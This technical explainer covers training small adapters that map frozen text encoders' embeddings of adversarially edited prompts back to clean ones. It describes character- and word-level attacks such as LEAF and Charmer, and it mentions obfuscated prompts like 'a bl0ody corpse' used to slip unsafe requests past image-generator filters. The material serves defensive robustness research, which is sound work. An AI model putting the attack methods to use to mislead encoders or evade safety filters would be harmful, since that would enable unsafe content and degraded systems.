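# Adapters that make frozen text encoders robust to adversarial changes in prompts

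## What is a frozen text encoder, and what would count as repairing it?

A text encoder is a neural network that turns text into one or more vectors (lists of numbers), called the text's embedding, for another system to use. A classifier can sort news stories by their embeddings, a search engine can compare a query's embedding with those of millions of stored documents, and an image generator can draw a picture from a caption's embedding. Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings, and mostly they do. But a misspelling or a single deliberately swapped character can change an embedding a lot, even when a human reader would barely notice the difference in the text.

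An obvious remedy is to retrain the encoder on altered text. The alternative is to keep the encoder frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers set by its training, stay fixed. A small attached module, called an adapter, is then trained to map the embedding of the altered text back towards that of the original. The original text is the clean prompt, and the altered copy is the attacked prompt. Some attacked prompts contain only random noise. The harder ones contain an adversarial perturbation, which is a change found by searching for the most damaging one within a limit, such as one character.

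### From a prompt to vectors

A text encoder first splits a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own numeric ID. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a text encoder and an image encoder trained together on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP's text encoder lower-cases the prompt and splits it by byte-pair encoding, which gives frequent strings their own tokens and cuts rare ones into pieces. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) explains, using the same prompt, that CLIP then adds a start marker before the text and an end marker after it, and fixes the total length at 77 tokens. The five words and two markers fill seven positions, and padding fills the other 70.

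The network then computes one vector per token, and this list of vectors is called the token sequence. CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, so the vector at "dog" depends on all the words before it. If somebody types "phpto" for "photo", the tokeniser will probably split the unfamiliar string into several pieces, and the vectors can change at every later position, including the end marker. The edit distance between the two prompts, which is the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, is only 1.

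Many systems use a single vector for the whole text, called a pooled embedding. CLIP takes the vector at the end marker, rescales it and multiplies it by a matrix. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), a paper on a small embedding model, lists the common alternatives: average all the token vectors, keep only the first or the last, or learn a weighted average.

Three other kinds of encoder matter besides CLIP. The first is BERT, built at Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018), which is the usual subject of research on text classification. Its base version has 12 layers, 110 million weights and 768 numbers per vector, and it represents a whole text by the vector of a marker placed at the front. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned, so it matters whether a "frozen BERT" was fine-tuned before it was frozen. The second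 is T5, also from Google, which is common in image generation. According to *oboro* (2025), it handles spatial relations and lettering inside a picture better than CLIP does, and generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine the two. The third kind is recent models built specifically to produce embeddings. The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) lists the Qwen3 family at 0.6 to 8 billion weights and 1,024 to 4,096 numbers per vector, with last-token pooling.

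Repairing an embedding requires knowing which of these outputs the next system uses. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points out that Stable Diffusion uses all 77 positions, although CLIP's training concentrated on the one at the end marker. *FullFlow* (2026) describes FLUX.1 as taking its main text input from T5's token sequence, with a pooled CLIP embedding as an extra. The pooled embedding may matter little. In *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) set it to zero in two generators and scored how well the pictures matched their prompts. In HiDream-Fast, the score on short prompts stayed at 30.3, whereas removing the token sequence cut it to 20.2. In FLUX schnell, zeroing the pooled embedding lowered the score by 1.1 points on ten-token prompts and 0.3 on 77-token prompts.

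An adapter that repaired only the pooled embedding would therefore seem to do little for such a generator, although attacking a vector is different from zeroing it. Starodubcev and colleagues also changed the length of a person's hair and the age of a car by pushing the pooled embedding hard in a chosen direction, and an attacker might manage something similar.

### Why operators leave the encoder alone

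Search indexes provide the clearest reason to keep an encoder frozen. A search engine encodes its documents once and stores the vectors, which can only be compared with query vectors from the same encoder. Google's *Embeddings* guide says that the embedding spaces of gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 are incompatible, so anyone who upgrades must embed all existing data again. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes days of accelerator time for hundreds of millions of documents, and twice the storage until the old index can be deleted. The paper also tests methods for reusing the old index and finds that they only delay re-encoding, because the operator must still encode every document to finish the migration.

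Image generators and classifiers both learn to use the outputs of particular encoders. *GRAN-TED* (2025) chooses and adapts the encoder before training the generator because that training takes so much compute. A classifier learns boundaries in one embedding space, so if the space shifts, the boundaries are in the wrong place.

The compute needed to retrain a text encoder is a relatively weak reason to keep it frozen. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Disciplined Diffusion* for putting a small network on top of frozen CLIP features. They write that retraining CLIP would take a lot of compute and memory and would be hard to deploy in existing systems. But Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their BERT fine-tuning results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's AI accelerators. Updating whatever depends on the encoder often takes more resources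 than retraining the encoder itself.

Another option is to retrain an encoder while keeping its outputs close to the old ones. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, did this with CLIP's text encoder so that the new version could replace the old one in an image generator without further training of the rest. Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters*, argue that close outputs are not enough for many deployed systems, because stored indexes, published benchmark results and audits of a model's behaviour all depend on its exact outputs. They single out LoRA, a popular method that adds small trained matrices to a model's existing layers. LoRA leaves the original weights intact, but the added matrices are applied to every input, so the nearest neighbours of a stored vector can change without any error message.

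Tonmoy and colleagues' own method lets a frozen embedding model with 2 billion weights also encode sound and thermal images. Each new kind of input has its own set of adapters, one in each of the model's 28 layers. A gate turns them on only while the model encodes that kind of input, so the adapter code never runs on ordinary text, images or video. For these inputs, the researchers compared outputs with and without the adapters attached and found a maximum difference of exactly zero.

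Repairing attacked prompts on these terms is harder because clean and attacked prompts are both text. Tonmoy and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem. Their model can't distinguish a thermal image in their format from an ordinary picture, so the calling program has to specify which one it is sending. Attackers won't label their prompts, so a repair adapter must either run on every prompt, which risks changing the clean ones, or rely on a detector that will sometimes be wrong. In a search engine, the operator can at least apply the adapter only to queries and leave the stored document vectors unchanged.

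### The bottleneck adapter

The standard design comes from Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, who wanted to fit one BERT model to many tasks without storing a full copy for each. For an embedding vector z, the adapter computes

g(z) = z + W_up s(W_down z)

Here W_down is a matrix that compresses z to a much shorter vector, s is a nonlinearity (a simple function applied to each number, such as one that turns negative values into zero), and W_up is a matrix that expands the result to the original length. The adapter adds this expanded vector to z as a correction. Without s, the correction would be a fixed linear function of z. With s, the adapter can make large corrections to some embeddings and almost none to others, which a repair module needs to do to keep clean prompts nearly unchanged.

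With vectors of width 768 and a bottleneck of 64, each matrix holds 64 × 768 = 49,152 weights, so the two together hold 98,304. In practice each matrix also has a bias, a constant that the adapter adds after the multiplication. The biases add 64 + 768 = 832 weights, bringing the total to 99,136, or about 0.09% of BERT base. Houlsby and colleagues put two such modules in every layer. For the 12 layers of BERT base, that comes to about 2.4 million weights, or around 2% of the model.

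If training starts with W_up and the biases at or near zero, g(z) is almost exactly z, and the system initially behaves as it did without the adapter. Houlsby and colleagues found that training could fail when the adapter started too far from the identity function. The narrow bottleneck also limits what the adapter can repair. Regardless of training, its corrections can vary in at most 64 independent directions out of 768, so it can undo the damage from an attack only to the extent that the damage is concentrated in a few directions.

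On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, Houlsby and colleagues scored 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning of the larger BERT, but they did not study attacks. In *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters*, Han, Pang and Wu (2021) trained adapters inside a frozen BERT and found that a word-substitution attack on a sentiment classifier succeeded less often than against a fully fine-tuned model. They suggest that this gain was a side effect of changing fewer weights. Their adapters learned the task from ordinary text and never saw pairs of clean and attacked prompts, so the training did not specify what embedding an attacked prompt should have.

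### Two goals under one word

Where it ought to go depends on what the defender wants, and researchers use the word "adversarial" for two quite different problems.

One kind of repair is restoration: if a typo or a hostile edit changes "a photo of a dog", the encoder should still return the embedding of the clean prompt. Abad Rocamora and colleagues train for this by minimising the squared distance between the new encoder's embedding of the attacked prompt and the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. This target only makes sense if the user's meaning can still be recovered from the edited prompt. If the edit turns "dog" into "hog", the encoder is right to encode "hog", so Abad Rocamora and colleagues exclude edits that create new English words from their training.

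The other problem is redirection. Here the user is the attacker and disguises a request for forbidden content to get it past a filter. The defender wants an embedding that does not lead to the forbidden picture. *Keep It CALM* (2026) studies projections that push the embeddings of unsafe prompts into a safe region. It reports that with CLIP, T5 and a larger CLIP-type encoder, the projection moves unsafe prompts more than harmless ones. *SafeText* (2025) has the same aim but fine-tunes the encoder itself. Zhang and colleagues use their small network to recognise unsafe prompts, and then edit the offending part of the picture.

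An adapter that succeeds at restoring a prompt's meaning can fail at safety, and vice versa. If someone writes "a bl0ody corpse", with a zero, to get past a list of banned words, a perfect restoration adapter would give the generator the embedding of "a bloody corpse", which is what the requester wanted. But if a filter checks the embedding after the adapter, restoration makes the unsafe content easier to detect. A low rate of unsafe images is therefore not evidence that an adapter restores meaning, nor is a small distance to the clean embedding evidence of safety. The term "recovery" makes sense only for restoration.

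### Measuring recovery

Distance between embeddings is a poor final measure even for restoration, because a small remaining shift may still cross a classifier's boundary and a large one may not matter. It is better to measure the performance of the whole system three times: on clean prompts without the defence, on attacked prompts without it, and on attacked prompts with it. The recovery fraction is then

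(defended − attacked) / (clean − attacked)

It is 1 if the defence restores all the performance lost to the attack, 0 if it restores none, and negative if it lowers performance further. The clean cost is the performance that the defence loses on unaltered prompts.

Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of clean prompts and 40% of attacked prompts, and an adapter raises its accuracy on attacked prompts to 64%. The recovery fraction is (64 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.6. If the adapter also lowers accuracy on clean prompts to 78%, it gains 24 points on attacked prompts and loses 2 on the rest, so it improves overall accuracy only when more than one prompt in thirteen is attacked. That rate may be realistic for a public image generator with hostile users, but probably not for an internal search tool.

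Work on search indexes shows why it matters to subtract the attacked score. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) trains a small map from a new encoder's embeddings to an old one's, much as a repair adapter maps attacked embeddings to clean ones. Zhao and colleagues note that it reports 95 to 99% of the new encoder's recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. But on one typical pair of encoders in their own tests, the old encoder with no adapter already reached 94.7% of the new one's recall, so a score of 95% on that pair would show almost no benefit from an adapter. The best adapter they tried there reached 64%. Likewise, a claim that a defence "keeps 90% of clean accuracy" is hard to judge without knowing how much the undefended system would have kept. Subtracting the attacked score does make the fraction unstable when the attack does little harm. If an attack lowers the score by only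 2 points, an error of 1 point in the defended score changes the fraction by a half.

Results from Abad Rocamora and colleagues illustrate both measures on real data, though for a retrained encoder rather than an adapter. They sorted news stories by topic with a standard CLIP model, and an attack that could change one character cut accuracy from 74.4% to 44.7%. Retraining the text encoder raised accuracy under the same kind of attack to 60.1%, a recovery fraction of 0.52. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points on the news stories and by 3 points on ImageNet, an image-classification test in which CLIP's text encoder supplies the class descriptions.

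## Which small changes to a prompt mislead the encoder, and how are attacked copies made for training?

Before training an adapter, researchers must choose which changes to make to the prompts. A misspelling, a swapped word and a reworded sentence move an embedding in different ways, and an adapter trained on only one of them may give no protection against the others. The changes should preserve the prompt's meaning but must also move its embedding substantially, because the adapter learns little when the original prompt and its attacked copy already have similar embeddings.

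### Characters, words and paraphrases

The smallest change is a character edit, such as "phpto" for "photo". A word-level attack usually swaps a word for a synonym, and a paraphrase rewrites the phrase, for example as "a photograph of the dog". Some researchers restrict character edits to ones that look like ordinary typos, for example by allowing only replacements by a neighbouring key or by leaving the first and last letters of each word unchanged.

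Character attacks can mislead a language model with very few changes. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) introduced Charmer, which searches for the most damaging single-character edits. In one of the paper's tests, Charmer succeeded on 97.0% of texts, with an average of 1.6 character edits. TextFooler, a well-known attack that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded on 79.6%, with an average of 7.4 character edits. Charmer took 2.5 seconds per text, while TextFooler took 0.5.

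Word swaps also change the meaning more often than character edits do. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a word-level attack whose own developers reported that it changed the meaning of 56.5% of the attacked sentences, so they train and test only on character edits. Most readers can still tell which word a misspelling stands for, so the clean embedding remains a sensible target.

### What one character does to the tokens

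A misspelt word often breaks into several tokens, whereas deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) counted how many tokens each kind of edit alters in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*. Depending on the tokeniser, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

They then measured how much this matters for nine sentence-embedding models, with 23 to 335 million weights, and for 18 large language models with up to 72 billion. The main tests used four kinds of random noise: arbitrary character replacements, typos from neighbouring keys, errors typical of scanned text (such as "m" for "rn"), and deleted words. For the embedding models, the score was how well the similarity of two sentence embeddings agreed with human ratings. The nine models kept 87 to 89% of their score on clean text when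 10% of the words were deleted, but only 51 to 63% when 10% of the characters were replaced.

That comparison somewhat understates the effect of word deletion relative to character edits. If each character has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error, whereas deleting 10% of words affects only that 10%. Comparing the counts per edit is fairer, and a character edit still disturbs about two to three times as many tokens as a word deletion.

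The main finding is that the models differed from one another more under character replacement than under word deletion. As words were deleted, the scores of all nine embedding models fell along almost the same curve, varying by 2.2% around the average when measured relative to their scores on clean text. Under character replacement, the variation was 14.2%. The 18 language models showed a milder version of the same pattern, with 2.0% variation under word deletion and 4.8% under character replacement.

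Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenisers, which split the same misspelling in different ways. Among embedding models that shared a tokeniser, the variation under character noise fell to between 5.6% and 8.6%. This suggests that tokenisers matter, but models with the same tokeniser often share other features, such as their architecture. Stronger evidence comes from CANINE, a model that reads single characters and so has no word pieces to break up. The researchers gave it and three ordinary encoders the same further training. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score and the others kept 49 to 55%, while all four did about equally well when words were deleted.

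Even when a word edit and a character edit disturbed the same number of tokens, the word edit moved the embedding about three times as far. This may be because the fragments of a misspelt word still carry some of its meaning, which is lost when the word is deleted.

These results suggest that an adapter trained on typos for one encoder will probably not transfer to an encoder with a different tokeniser. They also suggest mixing several kinds of noise in the training data. Tao and colleagues trained two BERT models on pairs of related sentences, but for one model they replaced half of the pairs with clean sentences, each paired with a copy containing character noise. With 10% of characters replaced, that model kept 59% of its clean score, compared with 52% for the other. The noised pairs helped only against character noise. A mixture of character, word and keyboard noise worked just as well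 against character noise and kept the model's robustness to word deletion. These experiments involved retraining the encoder, so it is only a reasonable guess that the same holds for adapters on a frozen one.

### Where a paraphrase moves the embedding

A paraphrase can mislead an encoder even when all its tokens are ordinary. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) shows a picture of a dog that CLIP labels correctly when the choices are "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog", but labels as a frog when the choices are "photograph of the dog" and "photograph of the frog". Changing the wording around the class names can reduce the accuracy of models like CLIP by more than 6%.

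To see how rewording changes the embeddings, the researchers embedded the ImageNet class names in more than 400 caption templates and subtracted the embeddings for the standard template. The resulting displacement did not average out to zero. Replacing "a photo of a" with "an image of" pushes every class name partly in the same direction, as one might expect from swapping one constant phrase for another. The displacement also lay almost entirely inside the text subspace, the directions in which ordinary captions already differ from one another. A defender therefore can't remove it by discarding the components outside that subspace.

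In image classification, the shared part of the displacement does little harm. If every class description moves by the same vector, their similarities to a given picture all change by about the same amount, and the ranking stays the same. The lost accuracy must therefore come mostly from the part of the displacement that differs between classes. That part is harder to correct than the shared part, which an adapter could in principle cancel by subtracting a constant vector if it could identify the template.

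A bottleneck adapter can correct that remaining part more easily if it is concentrated in a few directions, because the adapter can only make corrections in a limited number of them. Chowers and colleagues report that the displacement is extremely correlated across dimensions. They measured the share of the covariance matrix's size that lies off the diagonal, and it was close to 1 for every model. But in a space of 512 dimensions, a correlation of just 0.2 between every pair of dimensions would already give 0.98, so this measurement can't show whether the damage is concentrated enough for a narrow adapter.

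The paper also offers a correction that needs no training. CLIP's picture embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions, and the vector g between their averages is called the modality gap. The method takes the main directions V in which the text embeddings vary and removes them from the gap:

g' = g − V Vᵀ g

It then moves every text embedding along g', towards the pictures. Since g' is perpendicular to the differences between captions, each picture keeps the same nearest caption. But the captions are now all closer to the picture, so random noise in their embeddings is less likely to change which one is nearest. Chowers and colleagues prove this for noise that averages to zero and is uncorrelated across dimensions.

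Rephrasing breaks both assumptions, yet the shift raised accuracy on reworded answers in A-OKVQA, a test of questions about pictures, without lowering clean accuracy. The researchers replaced each correct answer with another accepted one and also drew new wrong answers, so the gain doesn't measure robustness to paraphrasing alone. The method can't replace an adapter because it adds the same vector to every text, which leaves the difference between a clean embedding and an attacked one unchanged. It can help a system that matches text with pictures, but not one that needs the clean prompt's own embedding.

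### The damage to undefended encoders

Edits found by searching for harmful changes do much more damage than random typos or new templates. In a news-sorting test by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, changing one character lowered the standard CLIP model's accuracy by about 30 points. CLIP sorted stories from the AG-News dataset by comparing each story's embedding with those of four pictures, one per topic. A version with an image encoder hardened against altered pictures started higher, at 78.7%, but fell just as low, to 44.5%, so hardening the image encoder did not protect the text encoder. Accuracy kept falling as the attack was allowed to change more characters, and was nearly zero with four or five.

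Other tasks were even more fragile. On SST-2, which asks whether film reviews are positive or negative, changing one character cut the standard model's accuracy from 71.2% to 6.8%. Guessing would get about half right, so the attack could flip almost any answer. When the researchers described the AG-News topics in words instead of pictures, accuracy was only 54.8% before the attack and fell to 17.9%.

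These attacks also degrade image search and image generation. In a search for pictures by caption, CLIP ranked the right picture first for 49.1% of clean queries, 37.3% of queries with one changed character and 30.7% with two. The attack on image generators used only the text encoder and pushed the attacked embedding as far as possible from the clean one. The table below shows the results for two versions of Stable Diffusion. Similarity is the cosine similarity of the clean and attacked embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way. Caption match is a separate CLIP model's score for how well the picture fits the original caption.

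| Characters changed | Similarity, SD 1.5 | Caption match, SD 1.5 | Similarity, SDXL | Caption match, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 31.5 | 1 | 31.9 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 27.5 | 0.68 | 28.3 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 23.0 | 0.48 | 24.7 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 19.5 | 0.34 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 17.4 | 0.26 | 19.1 |

With two characters changed, a caption about a "griezly bear" in front of "g?rass" gave a picture of a footballer.

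Small word-level changes appear to mislead video generators. In *T2VAttack*, Li, Min and colleagues (2025) tested two such attacks on ModelScope, CogVideoX, Open-Sora and HunyuanVideo. In one, they generated a video with each of 64 random words placed in front of the prompt and kept the most damaging word. In the other, they replaced up to three of the words that mattered most to the video with synonyms. The match between video and prompt scored 80 to 83 out of 100 on clean prompts, 50 to 62 with the inserted word and 53 to 59 with the synonyms. For example, CogVideoX left the panda out of "a panda drinking coffee in a cafe in Paris" when "drinking" was changed to "drink".

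Li and colleagues also tried an attack that uses only the text encoder and adds five characters to the prompt. It lowered scores by at most 3.3 points on any of the four generators. On ModelScope, it moved the prompt's embedding about as far as the inserted words did, but that distance barely correlated with how much the video degraded (rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.08). The researchers conclude that displacement in the text encoder is decoupled from the meaning of the video.

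That conclusion may be too broad, given how much encoder-only attacks degrade Stable Diffusion's output. ModelScope also uses a CLIP text encoder, so the type of encoder is unlikely to explain the difference. But the five characters added to ModelScope's prompts leave every word intact, whereas the attacks on Stable Diffusion break up words such as "grizzly" and "grass". The Stable Diffusion attacks also moved the embeddings further, to a similarity of 0.56 after one character, compared with about 0.74 to 0.86 for the added characters on ModelScope. Either way, a large displacement does not guarantee a damaged output, yet the usual way to choose attacked copies for training is to look for the largest displacement.

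### Searching for the most damaging edit

Abad Rocamora and colleagues call their training method LEAF. They developed it for adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder itself, but the same search can supply pairs for an adapter. If f is the frozen encoder, g the adapter, S a clean prompt and S' an attacked copy within the allowed edit distance, the adapter's version of their objective is

minimise over g: the sum over prompts of max over S' of ‖f(S) − g(f(S'))‖²

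The inner maximum takes the most computation to find. A 50-character prompt can be edited in 101 places, counting the 50 characters, the 49 gaps between them and the two ends. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are about 10,000 possible copies at an edit distance of 1, and the encoder would have to process all of them to find the worst.

LEAF tests far fewer edits. It picks ρ positions in the prompt at random (50 in the main experiments) and makes ρ copies, each with a space at a different one of these positions. The encoder processes the copies together, and the attack keeps the position where the space moved the embedding furthest from the clean prompt's embedding. It then draws ρ random characters, tries each in that position and keeps the most damaging one. For an edit distance of 2, it repeats the procedure on the result. The published algorithm draws characters only from the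 alphabet, so it can insert or replace characters but not delete them.

Charmer searches more thoroughly than LEAF. It tests every place in the prompt, then tries the whole alphabet at the most promising ones. Charmer-20, the strongest version used here, keeps 20 places. For the same 50-character prompt, it tests about 2,100 copies, compared with 100 for LEAF. The number of copies also depends on the prompt's length, so it is awkward to attack a batch of different prompts at once.

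To test whether the shortcut weakens the training, the researchers fine-tuned a small CLIP text encoder with each attack for one pass through the data. They then attacked each resulting encoder with Charmer-20, changing one character per news story.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Seconds per batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer-20 | 76.70% | 60.17% | 118.19 |
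| Charmer-1 | 76.37% | 60.20% | 15.17 |
| LEAF, ρ = 50 | 76.63% | 59.80% | 3.23 |
| LEAF, ρ = 20 | 76.87% | 58.30% | 1.83 |

LEAF with ρ = 50 was 37 times as fast as Charmer-20, and its result was 0.37 points worse, about as much as results varied between training runs. Full training took 30 passes through 80,000 captions, or 18,750 batches. At these speeds, the attacks alone would take about 17 hours with LEAF and almost 26 days with Charmer-20, and longer for bigger encoders.

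A search that uses little compute could miss the most damaging edits. The researchers checked this on 100 news stories by trying every possible single-character edit. The edits LEAF found came closer to the worst case as ρ grew, and training with LEAF also reduced the damage from the worst-case edits.

### Pairs that teach the wrong meaning

The most damaging edit is often one that creates a different word. Attacks on captions limited only by edit distance changed "bear" to "beer", "stop" to "shop" and "bananas" to "bandanas", and the generator drew what the new captions described. Training on such a pair would teach an adapter to turn the embedding of "beer" into that of "bear", so a user who asked for a beer would get the wrong picture.

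LEAF's rule against creating new English words, which comes from earlier work on image generators, is meant to prevent this. The published algorithm uses a dictionary to count the English words in both prompts, and accepts the attacked copy only if it has fewer than the original. "A phpto of a dog" passes because "photo" is gone and "phpto" is not a word. "A ph to of a dog" fails because "to" is a word, so the count stays the same. If an edit fails, the attack undoes it.

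The rule is fairly crude. The dictionary has gaps, so "grass" can still become "grads". In an attack that allows deletions, "a head of lettuce" could become "ahead of lettuce", which has fewer words but includes a new one. The rule also excludes some harmless edits, such as an extra letter in a name that isn't in the dictionary. Still, it reduces the damage an attacker can do. On 100 news stories, the largest squared displacement that Charmer found averaged 82.6 without the rule and 58.4 with it.

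The rule had a large effect on training. The researchers started from the CLIP model with the hardened image encoder and fine-tuned its text encoder with and without the rule, using either random edits (ρ = 1) or searched ones (ρ = 50). They measured accuracy on attacked news stories and clean ImageNet pictures.

| Training edits | Attacked AG-News | Clean ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 74.7% |
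| Random, with the rule | 54.4% | 74.7% |
| Searched, with the rule | 63.2% | 72.6% |
| Random, without the rule | 57.6% | 74.7% |
| Searched, without the rule | 66.3% | 65.5% |

Without the rule, searched edits gave the best result on attacked news stories but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 9 points. With two characters changed per training prompt, ImageNet accuracy fell to 53.3%. This is probably because a news story has many words and keeps its topic when one changes, whereas ImageNet class descriptions differ only in the class name. In a check of ten of these descriptions, training without the rule had pulled their embeddings closer together. The encoder had learned to ignore spelling differences that distinguish one object from another.

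The comparison on news stories also favours training without the rule, because the attack used for testing could create new words too. Some of the extra 3 points may come from mapping different words to the same place, which would be a fault in most applications.

Word-level pairs need at least as much care. Li and colleagues took synonyms from a lexical database and kept only those with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, but one of their attacks still turned "a panda cooking in the kitchen" into "a ailurus cooking in the kitchen". Ailurus is the genus of the red panda, a different animal. Inserted words are worse because it is unclear what a generator should draw. Given "pomelo a cat eating food out of a bowl", a generator that adds a pomelo has arguably followed the prompt. An adapter trained to ignore the first word would handle this case but fail on many ordinary prompts.

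### Fixed and regenerated pairs

Random edits with the rule raised attacked accuracy by 9.9 points and searched edits raised it by 18.7, so a bit more than half of the benefit came without any search. Because random edits don't depend on the model, a defender can generate them once, before training starts.

Preparing the pairs in advance saves a lot of computation when the adapter sits after a frozen encoder. The encoder's output for a given prompt never changes, so the defender can run the encoder once on every clean and attacked prompt, store the embeddings and train the adapter on those alone. At four bytes per number, 80,000 pairs of 768-number embeddings take up about half a gigabyte. If the adapter has to repair whole sequences of 77 token vectors, the stored pairs take up about 38 gigabytes.

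A search can also produce the attacked copies in such a set, but it finds the worst edits for the encoder without its adapter. Once the adapter corrects for those, other edits become the worst ones, and the adapter is never trained on them. LEAF avoids this by rerunning its attack against the current model at every training step. This is also closer to how someone who knows about the adapter would attack it. However, each step then needs 100 more passes through the encoder for each prompt, and freezing the encoder does not reduce the compute these passes take.

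Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test searched pairs that stay fixed, so their ablation doesn't measure how much of the remaining 8.8 points depends on regenerating them. As a possible compromise, the defender could store the embeddings of, say, 100 valid edits of each prompt and at every step pick the one that the current adapter repairs worst. With 80,000 prompts, the pooled embeddings would take up about 25 gigabytes, and the encoder would process each edit only once. This would not work for adapters between the encoder's layers or at its input, because training them changes what the encoder computes for every prompt.

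## How can a small trained module move an embedding back?

Once a defender has pairs of clean and attacked prompts, they must decide where to attach the adapter. It can correct the pooled embedding or the token sequence, sit between the encoder's layers, or add trained vectors at the encoder's input. An adapter near the input can stop damage before it spreads, while one at the output is easier to train and leaves the encoder's computation unchanged.

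### Four places to attach an adapter

An adapter on the pooled embedding takes one vector and returns one vector. It needs no access to the encoder's inner workings, so it could even run on the output of a commercial service that returns only embeddings. *CDAE* (Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) puts a module of this kind after a frozen BERT. But pooling discards information. If the encoder averages its token vectors, the adapter can't tell which token was unusual. The adapter also does little for an image generator that takes its main input from the token sequence.

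An adapter on the token sequence receives many more numbers, 77 × 768 = 59,136 for the CLIP encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion. The simplest design applies the same bottleneck module to every position separately. This still takes only about 99,000 weights, but the module can't combine the fragments of a broken word any further than the encoder already has. Attention layers let positions exchange information, but a standard layer of this width has about 7 million weights. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, put one such layer between a classifier and an encoder that they had hardened and then frozen. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, use six, half as many as the CLIP encoder has.

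Adapters between the layers, like those of Houlsby and colleagues, can correct a broken word before later layers spread the damage to the rest of the prompt. A correction in an early layer also passes through all the layers after it, so it can change the final embedding in more than the 64 directions available to an adapter at the output with a bottleneck of 64. The defender needs the encoder's weights, though, and must run the encoder and compute gradients through it at every training step.

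The last option is to add trained vectors at the input. Prompt tuning places them before the prompt's token vectors, where they act like extra words but don't correspond to real ones. Prefix-tuning adds such vectors at every layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method for text generation, found that performance dropped significantly when only the input layer had them.

These vectors are the same for every prompt, which limits what they can repair. In an attention layer, each position computes a weighted average of vectors from other positions, and the weight on position i is proportional to exp(q · k_i), where q belongs to the position doing the averaging and k_i to the position it draws on. With a prefix, the result becomes

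(1 − λ) × (the original average) + λ × (an average of the prefix vectors)

where λ is the share of the weight that the prefix takes. The ratio between the weights on two real tokens is exp(q · k_i) / exp(q · k_j), with or without the prefix. So within one layer, a prefix can't shift attention from a misleading fragment to an intact word.

A prefix can change attention indirectly, because a prefix in one layer changes what the next layer receives. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) measured attention in large language models and found that prefixes changed it significantly, with longer prefixes changing it more. The prefixes still performed badly, so fixed attention ratios are probably not their main weakness.

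Adapters have two other advantages over prefixes for repair. First, according to *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021), an adapter computes its correction from a layer's output, while a prefix works in parallel from the layer's input and can change only the attention part. An adapter can therefore respond to damage that the layer itself has just caused. Second, an adapter can start as an exact identity function, whereas a prefix changes the embeddings of clean prompts from the first training step, because exp(q · k) is never zero and the prefix always receives some attention weight.

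A different kind of module at the input computes a new vector for each unfamiliar word from its spelling. *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost* (Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek, 2022) presents one that takes both the characters and the word pieces. These are the most direct evidence of what the user meant to type, since a module at the output receives only what the encoder computed from the pieces.

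### When one token becomes three

Training an adapter on the token sequence raises a problem that the pooled embedding avoids. The obvious target is the clean prompt's token sequence, position by position. But a misspelling can change the number of tokens, and then the positions no longer match. Suppose the tokeniser splits "phpto" into "ph", "p" and "to":

| Position | Clean prompt | Attacked prompt |
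|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | start marker |
| 2 | a | a |
| 3 | photo | ph |
| 4 | of | p |
| 5 | a | to |
| 6 | dog | of |
| 7 | end marker | a |
| 8 | padding | dog |
| 9 | padding | end marker |

A position-by-position loss would train the adapter to turn "dog" into padding and the second "a" into the end marker. A module that processes each position separately can't do this well, because the required change depends on how many extra tokens came earlier. An attention layer could learn to move every vector back by two places, but much of its training would go into learning this shift.

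One solution is to train only on edits that keep the number of tokens the same. Qiu and colleagues build their pairs by swapping one token for another, such as "nude" for "dressed", which suits redirection but leaves out most typos. Li, Zhou and colleagues add random noise to the clean token vectors instead of editing the text, so the clean and noisy sequences always have the same length. But the noise may not resemble the effect of a typo.

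A defender could also match tokens by the characters they cover. The "dog" at position 8 in the table would then have the clean "dog" as its target. For the broken word, the best match in CLIP is probably the last fragment, because CLIP processes text from left to right and the vector at "ph" can't contain information about later letters. The other two fragments have no natural target. Deleting them might be reasonable for Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose attention layers take a weighted average over the text vectors and ignore their order.

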